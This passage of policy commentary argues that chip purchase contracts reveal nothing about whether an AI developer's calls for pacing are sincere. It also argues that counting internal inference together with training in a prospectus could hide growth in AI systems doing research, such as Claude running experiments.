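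A developer that expected this kind of pacing could still want more chips to serve its customers. One that expected the effort to fail would also want them, to avoid falling behind. The contracts would look the same in both cases, and also if the calls for pacing were insincere, so the buildout doesn't prove hypocrisy or good faith.

The distinction between research and service becomes less reassuring as AI systems do more of the research. An AI designs and runs experiments through inference, on the same chips used to serve customers. If most of Anthropic's growth in compute went into running Claude as a researcher, its training runs could stay small while the activity Fist and Khan want to pace increased. The prospectus counts internal use together with training and research, so its figures can't show whether this is happening.
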